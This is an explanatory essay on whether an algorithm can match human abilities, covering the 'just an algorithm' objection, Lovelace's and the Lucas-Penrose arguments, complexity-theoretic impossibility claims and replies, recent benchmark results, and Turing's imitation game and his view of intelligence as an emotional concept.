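# Whether a mere algorithm can match human abilities, and why knowing how a result was obtained can lower our estimate of it

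## What is meant by "just an algorithm"

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that can be followed without further judgement to turn an input into an output. Every computer program runs algorithms. When a program plays strong chess, writes a decent poem or solves a hard problem, people often reply that it is "just an algorithm" and so does not really do what it appears to do. Similarly, a reader may admire a piece of work, then think less of it after learning that a machine produced it or what method was used. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists disagree about whether either reaction is justified, partly because people use the phrase "just an algorithm" to make different claims.

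### A table, a procedure and a network

The definition of an algorithm fits people as well as machines. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the digital computer by comparing it with a "human computer", a person who calculates by following fixed rules from a book. This person may not depart from the rules in any detail and has as much paper as the work needs. In the machine, a stored "table of instructions" replaces the book.

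Long multiplication is an algorithm in this sense. To multiply 34 by 27, a pupil takes 7 × 4 = 28, writes down the 8 and carries the 2, then takes 7 × 3 = 21, adds the 2, and writes the resulting 23 in front of the 8 to make 238. Repeating the steps with the 2 of 27 and shifting the result one place to the left gives 680. The two rows add up to 918. No step requires insight, and the method works for numbers of any length.

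A printed times table works differently. It is a lookup table, which stores an answer for each possible input, and the user reads the answer off without working anything out. A card that runs up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries, so it includes 7 × 8 but not 34 × 27. A card for every pair of four-digit numbers would need 81 million entries. The two methods overlap, though, because long multiplication also relies on a small table, the products of single digits. Most pupils learn these by heart, so a person doing long multiplication recalls some results and works out the rest.

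A trained network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that a training process has adjusted using examples, rather than on rules written by hand. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this process for large language models, the text-producing networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap between the prediction and the right answer, and repeats this over billions of steps. If the examples are multiplication problems, training does not dictate how the network multiplies. The network might end up with something like a table, something like the school method, or neither, and the only way to find out is to investigate.

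Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined two small networks of the same design, both trained to multiply four-digit numbers. The first was trained only on problems and answers, and got fewer than 1 per cent of products right. It learned some digits near the two ends of the answer but never the middle ones. A much larger network trained the same way did no better. The second began with examples that spelled out the intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed until only the problem and answer were left. It got every product right. The researchers found that this network forms products of pairs of digits, stores them, and fetches the ones it needs for each digit of the answer, a procedure recognisably related to the school method.

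A network need not learn arithmetic in the order taught at school. Pupils multiply from right to left because carrying starts at the right. In the experiments of *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), networks trained to multiply a 40-digit number by a single digit learned the digits of the answer from both ends at once, whatever order the examples listed them in.

Taken literally, "just an algorithm" is true of everything in this example. A computer runs a network by following exact steps, and even reading a card is a short algorithm: find the row, find the column, copy the number. So the literal meaning can't explain why the phrase is a criticism.

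### "It is not doing X, it is only doing Y"

The criticism usually follows the pattern in the title of the essay *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y*. The essay's typical examples of X are impressive human abilities, such as writing poetry, telling jokes, reasoning about causes or understanding concepts. Its examples of Y are dull computer operations, such as multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), sorting, querying a lookup table or predicting tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model handles). In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Aaronson mocks this habit as "Justaism", in which the model is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" function approximator, and so on.

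The claim "it does Y" is often true, but inferring from it that "it does not do X" is a mistake, because one event can have several true descriptions at once. The pupil with the multiplication problem is moving a pencil, following a rule, earning a mark and undergoing many firings of nerve cells. None of these descriptions rules out the others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls the mistake the "Redescription Fallacy" and compares it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

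A critic who redescribes a language model as a mere token predictor also needs a reason to stop at that description. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why nobody denies that the models predict tokens and says that they only crunch numbers. Anyone who finds "number cruncher" too crude has already accepted that a higher-level description can be true and useful, and so needs a reason to accept "predicts tokens" but reject "answers questions". The paper's example is a pair of models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but this does not explain why the baseball model does well on questions about pitchers and badly on questions about whisking an egg.

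To become an argument, the sentence needs another premise:

1. The system works by doing Y.
2. Nothing that works by doing Y can do X.
3. So the system does not do X.

The argument depends on its second line, which is hard to defend without also ruling out human reasoning. If Y is "multiplying matrices" and nothing that multiplies matrices can reason, a critic has to explain why the same is not true of firing nerve cells. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for the low-level explanation to replace the mental one. It must compete with the mental explanation, so that accepting the first means giving up the second, and it must be the better explanation. Most people do not think that an explanation in terms of neurons competes with the statement that someone added two numbers. On the second condition, "it multiplies matrices" fits any output,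 so it predicts none in particular, while "it has learned to add" predicts that the next sum will be right.

The two multiplying networks are a less philosophical example of the same point. Both only multiply matrices and apply a few other fixed operations, but only one can multiply four-digit numbers, so we cannot tell from that description which one has the ability.

A variant of the sentence appeals to training rather than machinery, holding that a model trained only to predict the next token cannot be doing anything as substantial as thinking. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that the same reasoning would make human beings "just next-child producers", since evolution selected them for leaving descendants. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses arithmetic as an example. Selection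 for reproduction shaped the brain, yet nobody does a sum by thinking about reproduction, so what goes on inside a system need not resemble the process that shaped it. The analogy defeats the inference, but it does not establish that language models think, and Hussain and colleagues grant that the world in which people evolved may have provided richer training than a mass of online text. They add that most current models also go through further training, on human ratings for example, so "only trained to predict the next token" is now often false.

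Some sentences of this form make good arguments, such as "This card does not multiply, it only lists products." The missing premise is that anything that only lists products will fail outside its list, and the card does fail on 34 × 27. A reader's comment under *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y* gives chess as another example. People once thought a machine would need general strategic thinking to play chess well, but programmers achieved this with methods that were useless for anything else. Calling such a program "only a chess algorithm" therefore tells the listener not to expect strategic advice from it on other matters.

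The essay itself makes the stronger claim that if anyone who can do X can use that ability to do Y with little extra effort, and vice versa, then it is meaningless to ask which of the two a machine is "really" doing. Another reader objects that two tasks rarely convert into each other exactly, and that where they differ, the choice of description leads to different predictions. That objection seems right, and it suggests that saying a machine is "just" doing Y is useful when that description predicts failures that describing it as doing X would not. Speakers often have such a prediction in mind without stating it. According to *Against LLM Reductionism*, the dismissive descriptions of language models suggest that the models have merely memorised their material and cannot cope with anything unlike it. This may be true or false of a given system, but the word "just" is not evidence either way.

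### What the speaker may be claiming

Someone who calls a system "just an algorithm" may mean any of the following:

- The system cannot match people at the task.
- The system matches people at the task but does so without understanding.
- The system matches people, but its result deserves a lower estimate than the same result from a person.

A good enough performance refutes the claim that a system cannot match people, but no performance can by itself refute the claim that it lacks understanding. Someone can accept the performance and still object to what produces it, as Ned Block and John Searle do in well-known thought experiments. When a commenter told Aaronson that GPT only seems to learn and interpret, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilisation. He holds that whether AI will equal or surpass people at every task is logically distinct from whether it will ever "truly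 think", and that a person could answer yes to either and no to the other.

We can think less of an algorithm's result without thinking that the algorithm lacks ability or understanding. Aaronson is impatient with Justaism, but he reports that he has never wanted to frame a picture or a poem he made with AI, however good it was, because he knew he could get a thousand others, equally good on average, by refreshing the browser window.

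An "estimate" of a result can concern its worth, the credit due to whoever produced it, or the evidence it gives of their ability on other problems. Suppose a teacher receives the answer 918 for 34 × 27 and then learns that the pupil copied it from an answer sheet. The answer is still correct and useful, but the pupil deserves no credit for it, and it is almost no evidence that the pupil can solve the next problem. Few people would give a pocket calculator credit for 918 either, but its answer, together with knowledge of how the device works, is excellent evidence that it will get the next problem right.

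Correct answers can stop being evidence of how someone will do on the next problem, even when nobody has cheated. Grzankowski and colleagues, in *Deflating Deflationism*, imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's. One explanation is that the tutor has been reusing questions and the student has memorised the answers. Every mark on the old tests was correct, but the tutor was wrong to expect similar results on new questions. Learning how the student got the answers should change that forecast. Whether it should also lower the worth of the result, or the credit given for it, is a separate question.

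### The Turing test, and the words in dispute

The best-known proposal for comparing machines with people is the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Turing adapted it from a party game, the "imitation game", in which an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman and tries to work out who is who from typed answers, without seeing or hearing them. He asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. He proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to deserve discussion.

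The key words in this dispute vary in meaning. "Know" usually means having information in a form one can use to answer and act. "Think" means reaching an answer through steps that bear on it, rather than having it ready. "Understand" is the strongest of the three and means having a grasp of the matter that carries over to altered and unfamiliar cases, which the student with the memorised answers lacks. Some writers require more, such as a connection between words and the things they stand for. Hussain and colleagues complain that people who dismiss language models often fail to state which capacity is supposed to be missing, so it helps to ask.

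Whether a language model has beliefs can depend on how strictly "belief" is defined. On one account that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss in *Deflating Deflationism*, a belief is an internal state that has a certain content and plays the right part in causing its owner's behaviour. A language model might have states like that. On a stricter account, a belief must also cause discomfort when the facts go against it, and then a model might have none. Grzankowski and colleagues favour cautious use of the less strict senses of "belief" and "knowledge", provided that the speaker makes clear which sense is meant.

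Consciousness, meaning having experiences such as pain or joy, is a separate question. A programmer can write a program that prints a scream whenever someone presses a button, and the scream is poor evidence of pain. Language models learn from text full of human reports of experience, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this training plausibly explains a model's own reports completely, and that this explanation competes with the idea that the model feels anything. The same argument does not work against a model's ability to do arithmetic. A network trained on many sums may have learned to add, and we can find out by testing it on new sums, whether or not it has experiences.

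## The view that no algorithm can match human abilities

People who call a system "just an algorithm" often mean that it will never be able to do everything people can. Three arguments for this view have attracted the most serious replies. The first, Ada Lovelace's remark about Charles Babbage's computer, is about originality. The second, based on Gödel's theorem, is about mathematical insight. The third, based on computational complexity theory, is that an algorithm with every human ability could exist, but nobody could find it by training a machine on human data.

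### Lovelace's objection

Lovelace was an English mathematician who wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never completed. In a memoir that Turing quotes, she wrote that the engine has "no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what we know how to order it to perform. Applied to computers in general, her objection is that anything clever in the output must have come from the programmer.

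Turing thought Lovelace's claim went beyond her evidence. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines of her day gave her no reason to believe a machine could think for itself, but that this did not make it impossible. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, a large and fast enough Analytical Engine could have done so too. This doesn't prove that any computer can, but it means Lovelace could not settle the question by looking at what Babbage's machine was designed to do.

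One version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who can be certain that their own original work did not simply develop from what they were taught or result from following well-known general principles. Few people are original if originality means owing nothing to teaching or such principles, and a critic who uses a weaker definition has to explain why a machine could not meet it.

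Another version of this view is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, though he admitted that this was largely because he was hasty and careless in calculating what they would do. More seriously, he argued that the objection rests on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will produce, just as a pupil can know every rule of long multiplication without knowing what 34 × 27 is.

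Surprise alone is a poor test of originality, however. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Nobody would call those replies original. In a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if its program led it to do something both interesting and unanticipated by its makers. He expected critics to answer that the creative act was his own, in noticing the surprise. But noticing a surprise from a person or a book takes the same creative act, so this objection would count against human authors too.

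Turing's best answer was the learning machine. He estimated that about sixty people working for fifty years might write a program for the imitation game by hand, if none of their work was wasted. He suggested programming something like a child's mind instead and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine. Turing explained that a machine can learn, even though unchanging rules are supposed to determine everything it does, because the rules for learning stay fixed while learning changes other, more temporary rules. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States.

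Trained networks fit this description well. The training procedure stays the same while the parameters change, and Bai and colleagues had to examine their successful network to find out how it multiplied. It is false that such a system "can only do what we know how to order it to do." The network's ability still depends on examples that people chose or wrote, which may affect how much credit it deserves, but a human pupil also depends on teachers and textbooks.

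### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The second argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and exact rules for deriving statements from them. Because the rules are exact, a computer can list everything that such a system proves. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements.

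The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), argued from this that minds are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that an algorithm produces every arithmetical statement that a certain mathematician could ever establish. Call the corresponding formal system F.
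2. From the rules of F, Gödel's method constructs an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly when F does not prove it.
3. If F proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable, which amounts to the denial of G. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, and so G is true.
4. The mathematician follows this reasoning and sees that G is true.
5. The mathematician has now established something that F does not prove, which contradicts the first step.

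F could be any formal system of this kind, so the conclusion is that no algorithm can match the mathematician. A larger computer would not help, because it would correspond to another system with its own unprovable sentence. Penrose concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

The usual objection is to step 4, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised it in *Minds and Machines* (1960), before Lucas's paper appeared. Step 3 establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be the system behind the mathematician's own reasoning, and Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if the mathematician's reasoning did correspond to F, the mathematician could not establish that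 F is consistent either, and the argument would stop at step 4.

People do not seem to be able to reliably tell whether their own reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege believed he had based arithmetic on principles of pure logic, until Bertrand Russell showed him in a 1902 letter that these principles led to a contradiction.

Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are slips, which we correct when we notice them. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including that 2 + 2 = 5, but people do not believe just anything. Penrose considered the results that mathematicians as a community would regard as unassailable after correcting their mistakes. These replies give us reason to trust mathematical reasoning, but they do not establish that it is consistent. A machine could also be built to withdraw a statement after finding a contradiction. Penrose concluded, more carefully,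 that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning one that leads only to truths. They might still use an algorithm too complicated for them to recognise as sound, or one that sometimes goes wrong. Penrose argued against both possibilities, but most logicians who have written on the argument remain unconvinced.

Turing had discussed a similar objection in 1950, using his own result about computers. Suppose that a machine, C, answers questions about what other machines will do. We can design a second machine, D, that gets C's prediction of what D will do and then does the opposite. C must therefore either give a wrong answer about D or fail to answer. Turing replied that critics had asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He also noted that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased when a machine does,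 and that someone who outwits one machine has not beaten all machines, because another might answer the same question correctly.

Similar sentences can also easily be made up for people. In a 1962 reply to Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. We would not conclude that his abilities are inferior. Likewise, even if the Gödel argument worked, it would identify a special sentence for each machine, but it would not show that machines must fail at writing novels, diagnosing illness or proving the theorems that mathematicians usually care about.

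### Learning human behaviour from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some algorithm behaves as people do. But they claim to have proved that finding such an algorithm by learning from human data is intractable, meaning that the time or other resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could solve it at a realistic scale.

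Tractable and intractable problems differ in how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A method that takes n² steps on an input of n bits needs 100 steps for 10 bits and 10,000 for 100 bits. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 1,024 steps for 10 bits but more than 10³⁰ for 100 bits. Faster computers help very little when the number of steps grows exponentially.

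The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like system and has much better conditions than real engineers do. She can draw as many samples as she likes of situations paired with how people behave in them, although each sample takes time to process. The data contain no errors, she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to exist within her limit on program size. She does not even need to copy human behaviour well. Her algorithm, A, has to satisfy

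Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation. The left-hand side is the probability that the algorithm does something human-like, and the fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance. If people would show only one of four possible behaviours, chance is 25 per cent. The extra amount, ε(n), can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With n = 100 and an extra amount of 1/n², for example, 25.01 per cent would be enough. Dr. Ingenia's method needs only a chance of finding such an algorithm that is not negligible in the same sense.

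The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each string labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether a small, efficient program can predict every label or no program of that size can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

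Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. We could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, let it produce a program, and test that program on new strings. We would repeat this enough times, and if the best program did noticeably better than chance, we would answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, we would answer that none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so such a method cannot exist.

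"Intractable" here means NP-hard. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would give us efficient methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist, but nobody has proved this, so the practical conclusion depends on that belief as well as on the theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue from their theorem that any system produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply this to human thinking as a whole and to particular abilities such as language, reasoning and problem-solving, because people can use each of these abilities in an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that dividing the work up would not help, because if engineers could efficiently build the parts and put them together, they would have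 an efficient method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks that the proof addresses a different question from the paper's. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that Dr. Ingenia is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might work on human behaviour but fail on some of these other sources, in which case there would be no contradiction. The proof establishes that no efficient method can learn from every such source, and computer scientists already knew that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples.

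The difference matters because human behaviour has a lot of structure. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and photographs of the world contain regular patterns. Guerzhoy compares the proof to arguing that a particular logic puzzle must be hard because puzzles of its type are hard in the worst case. Some puzzles of that type have a structure that makes them easy.

He also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks that machines can learn. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to human thinking, so we could replace "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled images. The proof would then show that learning to classify those pictures is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do so years ago. It would also show that it is intractable to learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below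 the middle of the scale, which is obviously easy to learn.

Networks succeeded on ImageNet partly because their design suited natural images. Researchers call such a built-in tendency an inductive bias. It can make one kind of data much easier to learn, though it does not help with every possible set of data. In a report on a talk by van Rooij, Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for the study of language and literature, described the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification matters because a useful inductive bias might be such an assumption. Children also start out favouring some ways of learning over others.

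A defender could reply that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human-level intelligence as able to use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems, and someone with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. If human data included the results of every possible algorithm, some of it would be impossible to learn efficiently. Guerzhoy finds this reply incomplete. People have small working memories, so they usually write down their intermediate steps in long calculations, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from. The two multiplication networks are a small example, since only the one that began with worked steps learned to multiply. It is also unclear whether people carry out anything close to every possible algorithm.

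Some human data would be impossible for any machine to learn from, such as messages encrypted with a secret random key that the machine never sees. But a machine's failure to predict those messages would be little evidence about whether it could reason or hold a conversation. To repair the proof, one would have to show that some of the unlearnable behaviour is important to human abilities.

In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the conclusion and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. They do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. Unless someone fills the gap he identified, the theorem gives us no reason to think that learning human abilities is intractable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved it tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable.

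### What machines have done so far

Turing listed things people said a machine would never do, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He thought most of these claims came from generalising from the machines people had seen, which were ugly, specialised and useless for any slightly different purpose. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

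Mathematics is a good test of such claims because many problems have checkable answers. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best system solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 Tier 4 problems when Epoch released them in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the level saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer be used to distinguish the best systems.

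The two scores come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a revision that corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The corrections could explain some of the increase, but a rise from one problem in twenty to nearly all of them is far too large for that to be the main explanation. Anyone who said in 2025 that no algorithm would solve problems like these was wrong.

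This record weakens the three arguments less than it might seem. The people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so solving them does not show that a machine can originate a new result, though systems have since worked on open mathematical problems too. The Gödel argument does not imply that a machine must fail at any particular problem in FrontierMath. But the success makes it less plausible that solving hard mathematical problems requires a kind of insight that computers lack, and that belief was part of what made Penrose's conclusion attractive.

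As for the intractability argument, van Rooij and Guest allow that a system may mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", and a fixed set of mathematics problems is probably one of these. Their theorem is also about resembling people, and a machine can match or exceed a human ability without resembling them. A system that solves nearly every Tier 4 problem, for example, does not behave like any ordinary person. Turing made the same distinction when he pointed out that a machine might give itself away in the imitation game by being too accurate at arithmetic, and would have to make deliberate mistakes to avoid this.

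By the autumn of 2026, AI systems still could not reliably carry out long research tasks without help. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Open-ended research was even harder. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. Treating what the tested systems could do in 2026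 as a permanent limit would repeat the mistake that Turing described.

A claim that no algorithm can do some named task is refuted as soon as one algorithm does it, and several such claims have turned out to be false. The claim that no algorithm can match at least one human ability is much harder to refute, because each success leaves other abilities to point to. None of the three arguments establishes this second claim, and van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that it is false. Still, success at mathematics does not show that algorithms can match people at everything else. Someone who believes that a limit exists can make the claim testable by naming the ability and the performance that would change their mind.

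## The view that results are what count

On the results view, a system deserves credit for an ability if it performs well enough, whatever produces the performance. If a critic names the performance that would prove an ability and a machine then gives it, that settles the question. People usually treat Turing as the founder of this view and the imitation game as its clearest statement. But he also tried to explain why a good performance so often fails to convince people. He thought we stop seeing intelligence in a thing once we know how it works.

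### Why the judge cannot see the machine

Turing hid the players from the judge because he wanted the game to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, just as we don't penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh to make it more human. He returned to the irrelevance of physical qualities in January 1952, in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts his remark that nobody in the debate cared that the brain has "the consistency of cold porridge".

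Typed questions can still cover almost any subject. One of Turing's sample questions asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying it never could write poetry. Another asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing does not comment on the mistake, but it is the kind a person makes.

A machine could fail Turing's test and still think, so a failure proves little. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, but answered that we need not worry about it if a machine can play the imitation game well. A pass is therefore supposed to be good evidence of thinking.

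Turing defended treating a pass as good evidence in his reply to Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this demand, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same standard would prevent us from knowing that any other person thinks. In practice, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing the point.

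When we doubt that somebody understands a subject, we ask questions. Turing noted that examiners already use a two-person version of his game, the oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his imaginary example, the candidate is a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, and the machine answers that people take the phrase to mean a typical winter's day. A recording of somebody reading a sonnet could not answer these questions, because each one depends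 on the previous answer.

I know that I work things out when I answer such questions, and other people have brains and schooling much like mine, so I can reasonably assume that they reach their answers in a similar way. I can't assume this about a machine. The oral examination partly meets this difficulty, since the examiner doesn't rely on anatomy either. A student with a good brain may have learned the material by rote, and questioning exposes this. But examiners know how students bluff, and a machine might answer convincingly without working things out, by methods no student could use.

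Turing's forecasts about the test have had mixed results. In 1952 he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. This sounds more pessimistic than his 1950 forecast, but that one was for an easier test, with only five minutes of questioning and judges wrong just three times in ten. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute, three-way tests chose GPT-4.5, which they had instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73 per cent of the time. That is well above the rate Turing forecast in 1950. He also predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", and that has not happened.

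### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

Turing gave a reason to expect resistance two years before his famous paper. *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, ends with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". There he argues that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people might therefore disagree about the same object because one of them has found out the rules it follows.

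The report then describes a chess experiment that uses a "paper machine", which is a person carrying out a program's rules by hand. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates the paper machine. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the paper machine, with the moves passed between the rooms. Turing wrote that C may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he is playing, and that the setup was an idealised version of an experiment he had done. He also reported that playing such a machine gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive".

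He did not report how many games or guesses there were, so this is only an anecdote, but the arrangement illustrates his claim well. B looks up each move in the rules and has no reason to imagine intelligence in it, while C, who receives the same moves without the rules, may well imagine it.

In the 1952 discussion, Turing applied the idea to people. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, quotes his remark that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking. He added that one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we do not understand. Making a thinking machine would then mean making one that does interesting things without our quite understanding how.

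He did not adopt this as his definition. Earlier in the discussion he had said that he did not want to define thinking and saw no need for the speakers to agree on a definition. It would also be an odd definition, because if neuroscientists one day explained every step by which a mathematician finds a proof, she would no longer count as thinking, although nothing in her head had changed. An explanation can change our inclination to call something thinking without changing the thing itself, which gives us a reason to distrust the inclination.

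### Was Turing a behaviourist?

Most readers have taken Turing for a behaviourist, someone who holds that saying a thing thinks means only that it behaves, or would behave, in certain ways. Jack Copeland, introducing the 2004 edition of Turing's paper, quotes Ned Block calling the test a "behaviorist definition of intelligence" and two other writers calling it an operational definition, one that defines a thing by the procedure for detecting it. The idea reached a wide public through the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes the novel's passage on the computer HAL, according to which a machine that can hold a long conversation indistinguishable from a person's is thinking "by any sensible definition of the word".

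Copeland finds no support in Turing's writing for the view that thinking simply means winning the game. Turing called the game a "criterion", and he allowed that a machine might think and still lose, which would be impossible under that view. Copeland compares winning to spontaneous breathing, which is enough to show that someone is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky likewise said that Turing suggested the test as one way to evaluate a machine, not as *the* way to decide whether it was really intelligent.

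Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, goes further. She argues that the game primarily measures the judge's reaction rather than the machine's behaviour. Someone interested only in behaviour could set the machine a list of problems, but Turing added a judge, a human rival and an attempt to deceive, and counted how often the judge went wrong. Proudfoot connects this with Turing's 1948 report, reading his "emotional concept" as what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one that applies to a thing partly because of how observers react to it. Colour and beauty are the usual examples. Many philosophers hold that a thing is red only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Proudfoot's version of Turing's criterion is roughly that a computer thinks if, in the actual world and with no limits on the questions, it appears intelligent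 to an average judge in the imitation game.

On this view, what counts is how a thing seems under normal conditions, not each person's taste. A red thing is still red when it looks grey at dusk. Nor is intelligence decided by public vote, and Turing himself called it absurd to look for the answer to "Can machines think?" in a Gallup poll. The rules of the game are supposed to supply the normal conditions. Hiding the players removes one source of bias, and including a human rival removes another, since a judge who tends to see minds everywhere will see one in both players. Judges in real contests have also been wary of the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person. The judge must be average, which in 1952 meant someone who was not an expert on machines.

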